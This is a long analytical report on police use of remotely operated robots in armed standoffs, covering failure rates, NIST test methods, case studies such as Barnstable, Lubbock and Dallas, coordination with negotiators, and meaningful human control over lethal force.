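In one of the studies that Carlson reviewed, 94% of the failures halted the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. In two other datasets, people could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field. According to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, Carlson called a failure field-repairable if someone could fix it in favourable conditions with the equipment that normally travels with the robot. Conditions are not favourable in a hallway with a gunman at the end of it, so the two-thirds figure overstates what police could repair during a standoff.

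Other robots of the period did no better. Carlson and Murphy noted that 35 failures occurred in 32 days in the PANTHER study of 1997. *ground drones falling apart* (2003), citing National Defense magazine, gave an 80% failure rate for a 30-pound military robot. The article didn't define that rate, so it is hard to compare with an MTBF. Cold and rain could stop the robot, and crews had to change its batteries every hour and a half.

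### Little public data since

These figures are more than 20 years old, and no police force, army or test body appears to have published comparable ones for current robots in 2025 or 2026. Boston Dynamics publishes a failure rate for Spot, but it covers only the hardware stop function, not the legs, radio or cameras.

Modern robots are probably more reliable than those Carlson and Murphy studied, since batteries, radios and onboard computers have improved. But nobody outside the manufacturers and their customers can tell how much more reliable they are. The old results are still partly relevant because some of the Seattle bomb squad's robots are nearly 20 years old.

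A single squad would struggle to estimate its robot's reliability from its own records. Suppose it logs 200 hours of use and five failures. The observed mean time between failures is 40 hours, but with so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 123 hours. Squads with the same model would learn much more by pooling their logs, as long as they agreed on what to count. Each log would need to record the hours of use, what failed, what the robot was doing at the time and how long it stayed out of service.

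### The odds of lasting a standoff

An MTBF of 24 hours does not mean that a robot will run for 24 hours and then fail. If the failure rate is constant, so that a robot is no more likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first, the chance that it lasts for time t is

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

For a six-hour standoff, this gives e^(−6/24) = e^(−0.25), or about a 78% chance that the robot runs throughout without a failure. It would fail in more than one such standoff in five. With the earlier MTBF of eight hours, the chance would be 47%. In a standoff as long as the 31-hour one in San Diego, even a robot with a 24-hour MTBF would have only a 27% chance.

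These illustrations assume a constant failure rate, which could easily be wrong on a real call. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* proposes a version of mean time to failure that accounts for operating conditions. Those conditions can make a large difference. Suppose a robot waits in a hallway for five hours at its normal failure rate, then spends an hour on stairs and rubble, where the rate is ten times as high. Its chance of lasting all six hours drops to e^(−15/24), or 54%.

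Worn tracks and cracked cables make an old robot more likely to fail, and a newly repaired one may have a connector that isn't fully plugged in. The formula doesn't apply to batteries, because they run down on a fairly predictable schedule. At 90 minutes per battery, Spot would need four full batteries to work for six hours, and would have to return to the team for each change.

### Standard tests for response robots

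Because field data are so scarce, buyers have to rely largely on tests. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security engaged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for response robots, the remotely operated machines that emergency services send into danger. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes the finished versions. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* says that every test has an apparatus that others can copy, a set procedure and a scoring method, so results from different sites and dates can be compared directly.

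The operator sits out of sight and earshot of the robot and has to rely on its cameras and microphones. In one driving test in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), the robot drives laps for a set time, usually 10 or 20 minutes, straddling a 24-metre line on the floor and circling an obstacle at each end. A lap scores nothing if the line comes into view beside the robot, or if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator. Other tests use ramps, hurdles and an adjustable staircase, sometimes with debris on the steps. NIST has also drafted courses of stacked crates for legged robots.

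Buyers choose the width of a test course to suit the setting rather than the robot. The narrowest course, meant for homes, buses and aircraft, leaves 60 centimetres of clearance. A full evaluation typically involves 20 to 30 tests and takes less than a week.

Testing can also improve a design before police or soldiers depend on it. For a military purchase of small reconnaissance robots, NIST had manufacturers throw their robots over a 2.4-metre wall ten or more times and check after each throw that the cameras, audio and steering still worked. Some manufacturers changed their wheels or materials as a result. NIST judged the final robots clearly more reliable, though its guide gives no before-and-after failure rates.

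### What ten successes prove

A robot passes a test at a given difficulty with no failures in 10 attempts, no more than one in 20, or no more than three in 30. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of ten successes in a row is p^10. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives

p = 0.2^(1/10) ≈ 0.85

Ten straight successes support a success rate of at least 85% with 80% confidence, because a robot with a lower rate would have less than a one in five chance of achieving them.

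NIST claims slightly less for its tests, 80% reliability with 80% confidence. That lower claim fits the full procedure better because a robot that fails once in its first ten attempts can still pass by continuing to 20 or 30. With the extra attempts, a robot whose true success rate is exactly 80% passes about 20% of the time.

A passing result is weaker evidence when the developer can repeat the trial. NIST lets developers try a test as often as they like and withhold the results of unsuccessful trials. It requires 30 attempts in every trial after the first, which helps, but the same robot, with its 80% success rate, would still have about a 38% chance of passing at least once in three trials. NIST's reason is that developers learn more when a bad result has no consequences for them. That is fair, but a police buyer should ask how many trials came before the advertised one, or require the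 robot to pass again on delivery.

A pass can also hide failures that would matter a great deal on a call. In a made-up score sheet in NIST's guide, a robot climbs a steep staircase 30 times. It loses a track, flips over or drops its camera on three of the climbs, but still passes with 27 successes.

An operator who drives the robot well may still misunderstand the picture. In 2011 results that NIST reproduces, robots and their operators found between 65% and 100% of the 20 targets in a maze, depending on the robot, but correctly identified as few as 26% of those they found. In a house search, the equivalent would be seeing an object on a bed but not being able to tell whether it was a phone or a pistol.

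### From the test course to a house

The operators in these tests are experts chosen by the developer, and they are allowed to practise on the apparatus beforehand. Except in the radio tests, the robot stays within good radio range. Nobody shoots at it, throws a blanket over it or shuts a door on it. The operator doesn't have to listen to a negotiator or respond to a commander asking for a better view, and nothing in the building is unexpected. A police technician's first attempt in a stranger's dark apartment will therefore usually go worse than the published result.

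A police call also combines several tasks. If a robot has an 85% chance of completing each of five separate tasks, such as climbing the stairs, opening a door and searching a room, its chance of completing all five is 0.85^5, or 44%. Its true rates may be higher, since 85% is a lower limit, but a series of passes on single tasks can still make a robot look more reliable than it would be on the whole job.

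NIST designed the tests to measure basic abilities, not to imitate a standoff. A course with a different hostile person in each run would be more realistic, but testers could not repeat it fairly for the next robot. According to the guide, a robot and operator that cannot complete the relevant tests are unlikely to manage the real task, which seems right. The guide also recommends placing the standard apparatus inside larger exercises. For example, a police department could put a test staircase in a building the operator has never seen and have a colleague play the suspect.

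### People, batteries and spares

People cause some of the failures. Carlson divided these errors into slips and mistakes. In a slip, the operator intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the button next to the one that raises the arm. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when an operator judges that the robot will fit under a bed and gets it stuck there. Slips were more common in her examples, which suggests that clearer controls and regular practice would prevent more errors than lessons in tactics.

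Regular practice is difficult when calls are rare. Seattle received little more than one report of an explosion or bomb threat a week in 2026, and many may not have needed a robot, so a technician there could go weeks without driving one on a call. NIST calls operators' skills "very perishable" and says many emergency services already own robots but have struggled to use them effectively.

Supervisors can use the standard tests to measure the decline. If the developer's expert completes 20 laps in ten minutes and a police technician completes 12, the technician is working at 60% of the expert's rate. A fall to 40% after two quiet months would be a clear reason for more practice. According to NIST, more than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians have used the tests, a small number given Dow's estimate that the United States has about 2,400 bomb technicians.

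Training also wears out the robot. Rego reported that Miami-Dade's operators practiced four hours a week. At that rate, a robot with an MTBF of 24 hours would fail in training about every six weeks. This is partly a benefit, because a squad that has the parts can repair the robot before someone's life depends on it.

Failures caused by uncharged batteries are among the easiest to prevent. EmbeddedRelated advises designers to use battery packs that can charge inside the robot, from a wall socket or a car. For robots that need more than one type of battery, it recommends boxes of different colours and connectors with different pins, so that a tired technician cannot plug in the wrong one. Police can't redesign their robots, but they can keep them on charge, label the packs and record how long each pack lasts.

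A check before each call takes a few minutes. The operator can drive the robot forwards and backwards, work the arm, look through each camera and walk away with the control unit to test the radio. This should catch a flat battery or a loose track, but not a software fault that appears only after the robot has climbed a couple of flights of stairs.

For faults like that, the best protection is a second robot. Suppose the squad keeps an identical one switched off until the first fails. With a 24-hour MTBF and a constant failure rate, the chance of having a working robot throughout a six-hour standoff rises from 78% to

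e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25) ≈ 97%

This assumes that the spare starts at once and that the robots fail for unrelated reasons, but identical machines may share faults. Using a different model or a small drone as the spare protects against more of these shared faults, but the operator then has to practise with another set of controls. The failed robot may also be blocking the only doorway.

### When the camera goes dark

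Engineers often consider a machine to have failed safely if it stops when something goes wrong. This is reasonable for a robot approaching a suspicious bag, since the technicians are behind a cordon and lose mainly time, but much less so when officers are following the robot into a house.

Suppose a robot at the top of the stairs is watching a closed bedroom door while four officers climb towards it. If the robot shuts down, it does no direct harm, but the officers lose their view of the door when they are most exposed to whoever is behind it. A frozen picture would be worse than a blank one, because the team might keep climbing if the screen still showed the door closed after it had opened.

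At the same 24-hour MTBF, a robot has about a 1.4% chance of failing during a 20-minute entry, or roughly one failure in 72 entries. That risk may be worth taking, since entering without a camera is also dangerous, but failures are common enough that the plan should cover them. A robot that has lost only its ability to walk should keep its camera running as long as possible. The team can also place a second camera, such as a throwable robot, on the landing before anyone starts up the stairs. If the picture freezes or is lost, the operator needs to radio the officers at once, and they should agree beforehand whether they will then hold their position or go back down.

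## Robots in standoffs and negotiations

In a standoff, unlike in bomb disposal, the robot approaches a person who can react to it. That person can hear the motors, watch the camera turn and draw conclusions about what the police intend from every movement the operator commands. A negotiator on the phone may have to explain those movements.

### What police send a robot in to do

Police use the same robot for very different jobs in a standoff. New York's policy leaves the decision to send one in to a supervisor, but a supervisor who approves a look down the hallway at noon hasn't necessarily approved gas at two o'clock. It would be safer to approve each job separately:

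| Job | Who should approve it | What the person inside may perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Tactical commander, after telling the negotiator | Police watching, or the start of a raid |
| Carrying a phone or speaker | Negotiator, once the tactical commander agrees the route | An offer to talk, or a trick |
| Opening a door | Incident commander, after hearing from the negotiator | Police breaking in |
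| Delivering gas | Incident commander | An attack |
| Blocking or touching someone | Incident commander, on conditions set beforehand | An attack by a machine that may not respond to pleas |

Departments divide these roles differently, so the table is a suggestion based on what each job puts at risk, not a rule that police already follow.

Sending a robot to look is most useful when nobody answers, because silence may mean that a person is refusing to talk, unconscious or dead. In Round Rock, Texas, a SWAT robot found an unresponsive man during a search for possible explosives. Officers then went in and took him to hospital, where his condition was stable, according to City of Round Rock's *Police respond to barricaded subject*. Lieutenant Rego of Miami-Dade said at the Boston Dynamics webinar that negotiators had received no reply from a man in an apartment. Spot showed that he had already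 killed himself after murdering two people, Rego said.

A search that finds nobody is weaker evidence. In Glendale, Arizona, police broke two windows to fly drones into a house but didn't find the man they wanted. A small SWAT team went in anyway and found him wedged behind a water heater, as ABC15's *Glendale SWAT uses flash bangs, drones to arrest man hiding* reports.

A robot is most likely to help a negotiator by carrying a phone to the suspect. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Tactical Use of Robots in a Barricaded Suspect / High Risk Arrest* (2020) describes a standoff at a suspected drug house in the Midwest. Negotiators had called through loudspeakers for several hours without success. A robot then took a telephone to the door, and one of the suspects stepped out to collect it. After talking to negotiators, three people surrendered one at a time, and nobody was injured.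 Two officers walked beside the robot for part of its 150-yard trip down an alley, so it did not keep every officer at a distance.

A robot with two-way audio can let a negotiator talk with someone in a standoff without anyone having to pick up a phone. But the person can't easily hang up, and the microphone may pick up conversations they don't intend police to hear. The negotiator should explain both problems to them before relying on the robot's audio.

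Opening a door gives police a better view but removes a barrier that may be helping the person inside feel safe. Gas puts much more pressure on that person. It can make them leave only if they are able to, so the operator needs to look for injuries, locked exits and other people in the room before releasing it.

### Three robots in Greensboro

On January 31, 2012, a neighbour in Greensboro, North Carolina, called 911 about a man on his porch with a firearm, calling to God. The man was naked when police arrived and reportedly shot at an officer sitting in a car. The officer fired back, but neither hit the other. The man went inside and stayed there even after police launched tear gas into the house, according to Police Magazine's *Robots at the Ready* (2012).

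Police sent an Andros F6A to break open the front door. A smaller robot, the Dragon Runner, climbed the porch steps and found the man. It sent officers sound and video from inside until he picked it up and slammed it on the floor several times. Police then moved the Andros just inside the doorway and used it to communicate with him for the rest of the evening, replacing it with another Andros when its battery ran out.

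The man eventually came out and sat in a rocking chair on the porch. Officers from nearby High Point, who had relieved the Greensboro team, took him into custody with the help of a police dog. Police say he resisted. The department's spokeswoman said "we" had decided to use the robots because they could get closer than officers safely could. Her explanation did not include who approved each step.

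The man destroyed the robot that came to find him but left alone the one that stayed by the door. This suggests distance mattered to him too, although he may just have found a large Andros harder to pick up. Police Magazine does not report what anyone said to him through the robot, so it is unclear whether the conversation brought him out.

### Roscoe on the stairs in Barnstable

On March 6, 2024, police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, surrounded a house after a man allegedly held his mother at knifepoint. They got her and other relatives out, leaving him alone inside, according to The Washington Times (2024). He had fired a rifle at officers. The state police bomb squad brought two PackBots and a Spot named Roscoe to help the local SWAT team.

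Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) describes how Trooper John Ragosa then drove Roscoe through the top two floors and into the basement. He had checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle.

The man knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. Ragosa used its self-righting function to stand it back up and walked it up after him. The man, apparently surprised to find it behind him, knocked it down again and raised the rifle. The robot then lost contact, and the troopers later discovered that he had shot it three times.

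He next fired at a PackBot outside a sliding door but missed and hit an above-ground pool. SWAT officers put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon after. The standoff lasted seven hours, according to Police Magazine, and police told CBS News that no one was hurt.

The state police account shows that Ragosa was driving the robot, but not who decided that it should follow the man upstairs. Following him kept an armed man in view, but it also brought the robot close behind someone who thought he had left it on the floor. The account does not mention negotiators, so it does not show whether anyone could have told him what the robot was doing.

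Ragosa told Caplin News that the robot "took the rounds that could have been meant for somebody else" (*Massachusetts police robot dog prevents casualties (includes video story)*). This is a fair defence if the alternative was to send officers into the basement. If police could have waited outside, the robot may have drawn shots that the man would not otherwise have fired.

### The motel window in Lubbock

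In September 2024, a man wanted on a warrant fired from his room at a Days Inn in Lubbock, Texas, when police tried to contact him, according to the local radio station KFYO. He also fired at negotiators. The British website JOE, citing the television station KCBD, reports that he was visible through a broken window, talking on a phone and holding what looked like a Bible. A sniper shot him, and police then sent the regional bomb squad's robot to the window.

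The man threw a sheet over the robot, which probably blocked at least some of the operator's view. The operator shook it off. The man also shot at the robot, according to The Blaze, but the operator still sprayed tear gas into the room. After several minutes, the man crawled out the window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, pinning him to the ground. The standoff lasted nearly two hours, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*.

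SWAT officers then moved in and brought the man to a waiting ambulance. The operator had driven a heavy machine onto a man who had a gunshot wound and had just breathed tear gas, a scene that The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* describes as "almost comical". The operator probably could not feel through the controls whether the man was resisting or struggling to breathe.

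Police still had a strong reason to keep officers back, because the man had fired repeatedly and, if he still had a gun, could have shot anyone who approached to handcuff him. The operator might have been able to stop the robot beside him and use its camera to check his hands while officers gave him orders. Counter-IED Report credits the operator with pinning him but does not name anyone who approved it. Any approval to pin someone should come before the robot leaves the van, because an operator watching a man crawl towards the robot has only seconds to decide.

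### A magnet in Sacramento County

On June 18, 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a wanted parolee was hiding. He had reportedly been carrying a firearm earlier and was not responding to negotiators, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. A drone found him in the corner of a garage. Its pilot could see that he was alive but motionless, with a knife in one hand and the other hidden under his body (DroneXL, 2026).

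The team taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone. The pilot, Deputy Tom Lee, flew it to within inches of the man and lifted the knife out of his hand. Deputies concluded that he was in an altered state of consciousness rather than waiting to ambush them. They then used a robot dog to clear debris and sent in a police dog, which bit him and caused a minor injury, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

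After losing the knife, the man woke up, and deputies tried again to talk him out before his arrest. In this case, the drone did give them another chance to talk, although the attempt failed. Using the drone was also risky, because a tug on the knife could have woken the man, who might have had a gun in his hidden hand. However, no deputy was within reach of the knife.

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from the sheriff's office. Bindman reports in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* that the office called the operation a "nationwide first" and set its video to the theme from *Mission: Impossible*. Agencies have less reason to publicise an operation in which a drone wakes someone and causes a shooting.

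### Does distance lead to talk?

Police and manufacturers often claim that robots calm standoffs. Boston Dynamics writes that Spot gives police close-up views "without putting officers at risk or creating alarm in suspects". The argument is that officers out of danger have less need to act quickly, which gives negotiators time to persuade the person to surrender.

The claim that distance keeps officers safer is the easiest to defend. In Levelland, Texas, in 2021, gunfire killed a SWAT sergeant and wounded four other officers during a standoff. Police used robots and gas late that night to get the gunman out of a bathroom, according to KTTZ (2021). Nobody can know whether sending robots earlier would have saved the sergeant, but shots that hit a robot instead of him would not have killed anyone.

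Some danger remains even at a distance. A shot at a robot can hit something else, as one hit a pool in Barnstable, and in an apartment block the bullet could go through a neighbour's wall. Such shootings have also happened outside Barnstable and Lubbock. In another Sacramento County standoff, a barricaded man shot down a drone, according to CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*.

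Safer officers will not necessarily take more time, because fear for their own safety is only one reason police hurry. In Round Rock, police had evacuated a few dozen homes and closed most of a main road, and every extra hour would have kept people out of their homes. Officers holding a perimeter in heavy gear also get tired, and Rego valued Spot's speed partly because it spares them a long wait in the sun. A fast search can leave more time for talking, but it can also lead a commander to use gas sooner.

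The last step depends on the person being able and willing to talk. The phone delivery in the Midwest is good evidence for this step, because loudspeakers had failed for hours and the conversation began after the robot arrived. In Greensboro, the robot kept a line of communication open, but the standoff ended with the use of a dog and a struggle. The Barnstable standoff ended after police used gas, and the Lubbock standoff ended after gas was used and a robot ended up on top of the suspect. The man in Sacramento County was at first unable to answer anyone.

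These are anecdotes, and most of them come from police. Boston Dynamics' *The role of police robots in barricaded suspect incidents (white paper)* says it includes real-world examples and that more information makes a safer outcome more likely. That is plausible, but examples chosen by the company that sells the robot can't show how often it is true. A peaceful ending may also reveal little about whether the robot helped. FOX 35 Orlando's *Man arrested after multi-hour SWAT standoff in Palm Bay* (2026) reports that a man who had been hiding in an attic in Palm Bay, Florida, surrendered after several hours in which police had the help of a borrowed robot, but it does not say what the robot did.

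A useful comparison would match standoffs with and without robots by whether the person had a gun, had already fired or was holding a hostage. Otherwise, robots could appear to cause injuries if police mostly send them to the most dangerous calls. The study would also have to be large. If someone is injured in 10% of standoffs without a robot and 5% of those with one, researchers would need about 430 standoffs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few departments could collect that many alone, so they would have to pool their records, including injuries to both officers and the people inside.

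### Fear, interruption and easy entry

A robot may frighten someone who is paranoid, hallucinating or intoxicated. It has no face, it may speak in a stranger's voice, and the person may not know what it can do. The Greensboro man may have attacked the Dragon Runner out of fear or out of anger at the intrusion. English, in *How teleoperated robotics will change patrol response*, cites research in which the public viewed police communication robots favourably, but people answering questions about robots may react differently from a frightened person who finds one in their home.

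English, a police captain and former crisis negotiator, argues that keeping officers away from danger protects them and the public. It is fairest to compare the robot with whatever police would otherwise send. A robot that stops at the door and relays a familiar negotiator's voice may well be less frightening than a police dog or a line of officers with rifles. It may still be more frightening than a phone call, which is the better comparison when the person is already talking.

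Becher (2025), in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*, raises the concern that robots can't read emotions or subtle cues. With a teleoperated robot, a person reads those cues but is limited by what they can see and hear through the robot. A negotiator listening through a poor microphone may miss a change in someone's breathing that an officer in the room would notice. But the officer in the room might be too worried about being shot to listen carefully.

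Interruptions are easier to prevent. A robot that starts forcing a door while a man is explaining why he won't come out can undo an hour of negotiation. The negotiator needs to know about every planned movement and be able to delay it.

Becher also reports that civil liberties groups worry that robots could make police quicker to use force. The same concern applies to entering a home. A commander who would not risk four officers to look in a bedroom may readily send a robot, and the person inside experiences an intrusion either way. But a robot's entry can also replace a more dangerous one, as it may have done in Barnstable. To find out whether robots more often lead to extra entries or replace dangerous ones, a department would have to record what it would have done without the robot, ideally before sending it in.

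### A promise that nobody will approach

Suppose a man with a pistol has retreated to a back bedroom. He has been talking to a negotiator for 40 minutes and agreed to continue as long as nobody comes near. The negotiator has promised that nobody will. A robot is in the hallway, eight metres from the half-open bedroom door, and its camera shows the man's shoulder but not his hands. The tactical commander wants to move the robot to within two metres of the door.

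The man would probably see moving the robot as a broken promise, even if the commander argued that a robot isn't a person. If he hears motors approaching while the negotiator assures him that nobody is coming, he may conclude that the negotiator is lying or has no influence over the other officers. Either belief could ruin the surrender, because he has to trust the police's promise not to shoot him if he puts down the pistol and walks out.

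The commander's concern is also reasonable, since the man may be pointing the pistol at the hallway or at himself. But the closer view is useful only if it would change what police do. If the commander would pull two officers out of the hallway on seeing a raised pistol, pulling them out now would be simpler.

If police need a better view, the operator can first try the zoom camera from where the robot stands. The negotiator can also ask the man for permission: "Can the robot come as far as the bathroom with a phone charger?" The robot then moves closer only if he agrees, so the promise is kept either way. The negotiator could also offer to back the robot away if he puts the pistol on the bed.

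An emergency could justify breaking the promise. If the man stops answering after a gunshot, the incident commander may have to send the robot forward at once. The commander should still tell the negotiator first, even if only by a few seconds, and the negotiator should tell the man what is coming in case he can hear.

These choices are possible only if the robot's operator knows what the negotiator has promised. An operator who listens only to the tactical channel will follow an order to move up to the door without knowing that it may break a promise. A member of the negotiation team could sit beside the operator, and the robot could stay still during talks unless the negotiator approves a movement or the incident commander overrules the negotiator. When operators change shifts, the outgoing one would need to tell the incoming one which promises still hold.

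The negotiator's promises can also be broken if the robot loses contact and starts walking by itself. The team should choose what the robot will do if it loses contact, make sure this fits what the negotiator has said, and have the negotiator warn the man about it. They also need to plan for the battery running low. If the robot has 40 minutes left, the negotiator should tell him well before then that it will have to leave and that another may take its place, so that he isn't surprised when it moves.

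## When a robot is used to injure or kill

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a robot to kill a man with an explosive. Two years later, police in Maine used a robot to carry an explosive to a house with a man inside. Officers controlled both robots and decided when to detonate the charges, so the dispute is about whether police should have used the robots this way.

### Dallas, July 2016

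Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire near the end of a march against killings by police. He killed five officers and injured nine others and two civilians. Police trapped him on the second floor of a community college.

Negotiators normally talk by phone from a safe room. Larry Gordon, the negotiator that night, stood about 30 feet from Johnson with only drywall between them, and kept moving so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, Gordon recalls talking with him for four hours, though CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports two. When Gordon offered him the chance to explain himself to television crews, Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle."

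*Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) describes how Jeremy Borchardt, a SWAT officer who specialised in getting past barriers, looked for a way to end the standoff. Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many officers had come without gas masks. The team's rifles could fire through the wall, but officers did not know exactly where he was and were not certain that all the students and teachers had left the building. A robot with a shotgun moved so slowly that Johnson might destroy it before it fired. Borchardt settled on a robot carrying about a pound of explosive because it only had to get close to Johnson. He had already been using a borrowed robot to place small charges on doors.

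His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. The team normally used grams of explosive, and in a confined space the shock wave would rebound off the walls and grow stronger by an unknown amount. Officers might also have to withdraw so far that Johnson could escape if the charge failed. Borchardt eventually persuaded him, and Hertel told the team to start building the device and ask an explosives expert how much explosive to use and how far to pull back.

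Police Chief David Brown told CNN that he had asked for a plan that kept officers out of the line of fire, and that his team improvised this one in 15 or 20 minutes. Brown gave the final approval. Gordon kept asking Johnson open-ended questions while officers moved the robot to the other side of a wall from Johnson. They then detonated the charge, which killed Johnson.

The next morning, Brown said that other options would have put officers in "grave danger", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016). Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016) reports that he had feared Johnson would charge at officers and kill many more. Gordon, who had spent longer talking to Johnson than anyone else, still thinks it was the right decision.

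Using negotiation to distract someone from an approaching robot may make later standoffs harder to resolve. A barricaded man who has heard about Dallas has reason to suspect that a friendly question is meant to distract him too. That risk may have been acceptable in Dallas, where the gunman had killed five people and said he wanted to kill more, but it is a reason to use the tactic very rarely.

A grand jury declined to indict the officers in January 2018, according to KERA News (2018). CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that the district attorney said every police shooting has to go before a grand jury, so the review did not in itself imply suspicion. The decision not to indict also did not establish that the killing was constitutional. Authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts at the time, which made it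 hard for outsiders to judge how close Johnson was to surrendering or attacking again. Body-camera footage released in 2021 includes excerpts of his exchange with Gordon.

### Dixmont, June 2018

The Maine case began when Michael Grendell's friend told police that Grendell had shot at him and seemed to be having a mental health crisis. When state troopers arrived at Grendell's house in Dixmont on June 28, 2018, he came out in his underwear, asked if they were the "real police" and went back inside.

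Negotiators spent hours calling to Grendell over a loudspeaker. Whenever one spoke, he set off his truck alarm. One trooper took this as taunting, but Grendell later told a cousin he was signalling for help, according to Bangor Daily News' *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man’s house* (2018), which drew on police reports. At 5:15 the next morning, police used an armoured truck to smash a window so they could see inside. Grendell fired at the truck and kept shooting on and off for about four hours, without hitting any officers.

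Police then decided to blow open a wall to find out where Grendell was. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (July 2020) gives Grendell's account of what followed. The bomb team drove a robot towards the house to put a charge through a window, but Grendell shot the robot and disabled it. Sergeant Christopher Harriman reported that the robot was "dead" but the charge could still go off beside the house. On Major Christopher Grotton's instructions, Harriman detonated the charge, and the house collapsed.

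Grendell emerged from the rubble concussed and at least temporarily deaf, according to his complaint. Two troopers shot him after he picked up a rifle, but he survived.

The court had to assume these allegations were true at that stage, and police disputed his claim that they gave him no appropriate warning. The judge let some claims proceed against three officers who may only have witnessed the events, because an officer with a realistic chance to stop a colleague's excessive force can be liable for failing to intervene. Planning and carrying out the explosion allegedly took at least 45 minutes, which would have given colleagues far more time to object than they have when an officer suddenly fires a pistol.

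Grendell settled for $400,000 in November 2020, according to the Sun Journal. His lawyers had sought $120 million, but Maine law capped the award at $400,000, the Bangor Daily News (2022) reported. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether the explosion was lawful.

### Meaningful human control

Officers decided to detonate both charges, but a person can press a button without much control over what follows. In debates over military weapons, people who wanted a stricter standard called it "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

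The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for actions that come from a way of making decisions that is their own and responds to reasons.

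Suppose a gunman is behind a wall at the end of a school corridor, and a teacher may be hiding in the next classroom. Police send in a robot carrying an explosive. They want to stop the gunman from killing anyone else, but they also have reason to hold off if he surrenders and to avoid harming the teacher.

In one version, an officer watches live video and holds a trigger wired to the charge. If the gunman drops his rifle, the officer can decide not to detonate up to about half a second beforehand, roughly the time it takes to react. The robot therefore does well at tracking the reason to accept a surrender, provided the camera can see him. It tracks the reason to protect the teacher only if someone has checked the classroom. Tracing depends on what the people involved know. If the officer knows only that the chief gave an order, and the chief does not know what the explosive will do in a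 corridor, it is unclear whether anyone meets the tracing condition.

Suppose the officer uses a radio trigger and the video arrives two seconds late. If the officer takes half a second to react and the command takes another half-second, the explosive detonates three seconds after the moment the officer reacted to. The gunman could have dropped the rifle and raised his hands by then. The delay makes the system respond poorly to a surrender, but the decision to fire can still be traced to the officer. An officer who knows about the delay and fires anyway is responsible for taking that risk. If nobody told the officer, much of the responsibility lies with whoever chose or approved the equipment.

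In a third version, the robot chooses its own route and stopping place, and an officer with live video and a wired trigger decides whether to fire. The officer can still respond to a surrender, but the software has chosen where the blast will be strongest. It may treat the classroom wall as cover without accounting for a teacher who could be behind it. Police could improve tracking by requiring the officer to approve the stopping place before arming the charge. Tracing would also require someone to understand how the software chooses its route, not just how to operate the trigger.

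Dallas meets these conditions fairly well. Officers chose the target, the place and the moment for reasons they could explain, though Hertel's doubts about the shock wave suggest that they did not fully understand the effects. In Dixmont, police planned to detonate the charge even if Grendell disabled the robot, according to the Bangor Daily News. They meant to open a wall, but the whole house collapsed. The state police chief did not say whether anyone had expected that. If nobody had, the explosion fails the tracing condition, even though the court order names the officer who detonated the charge and the major who instructed him.

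A robot can meet both conditions and still be used for an unjustified killing if the people in control decide on one. Meaningful human control helps identify who must answer for that decision, but whether police should be allowed to make it is a separate question.

### Deadly force against a grave threat

The argument for letting police use robots to kill has three premises: police may use deadly force against someone who poses a grave threat, the means they use does not change whether the force is lawful, and a robot lets them use that force without putting an officer in danger. If all three are true, it seems strange to let police use a rifle but not a robot.

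American law supports the first premise, within limits. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a police officer who shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They should also give a warning where feasible.

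*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for force during an arrest, which is whether it was objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat and whether they were resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

Johnson was clearly a grave threat. But the allowance for split-second decisions is less relevant to a robot attack that takes time to plan. The Dallas team compared several methods, argued about the amount of explosive and waited for approval. Officers with that much time can reasonably be expected to consider alternatives more carefully than an officer who turns a corner and sees a raised gun.

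A robot's slow approach may also leave time for a warning. In Dallas, police had a good argument that a warning was not feasible, because it could have prompted Johnson to shoot the robot or run at the officers. In Dixmont, police were not trying to surprise Grendell in the same way and could have told him that an explosion was coming, though he might not have understood or responded.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging police force must consider all the circumstances, including events before the final moments. A police officer near Houston had jumped onto the doorsill of a car as its driver, Ashtian Barnes, began to pull away from a traffic stop. The officer shot him about two seconds later. Lower courts had considered only the danger in those two seconds.

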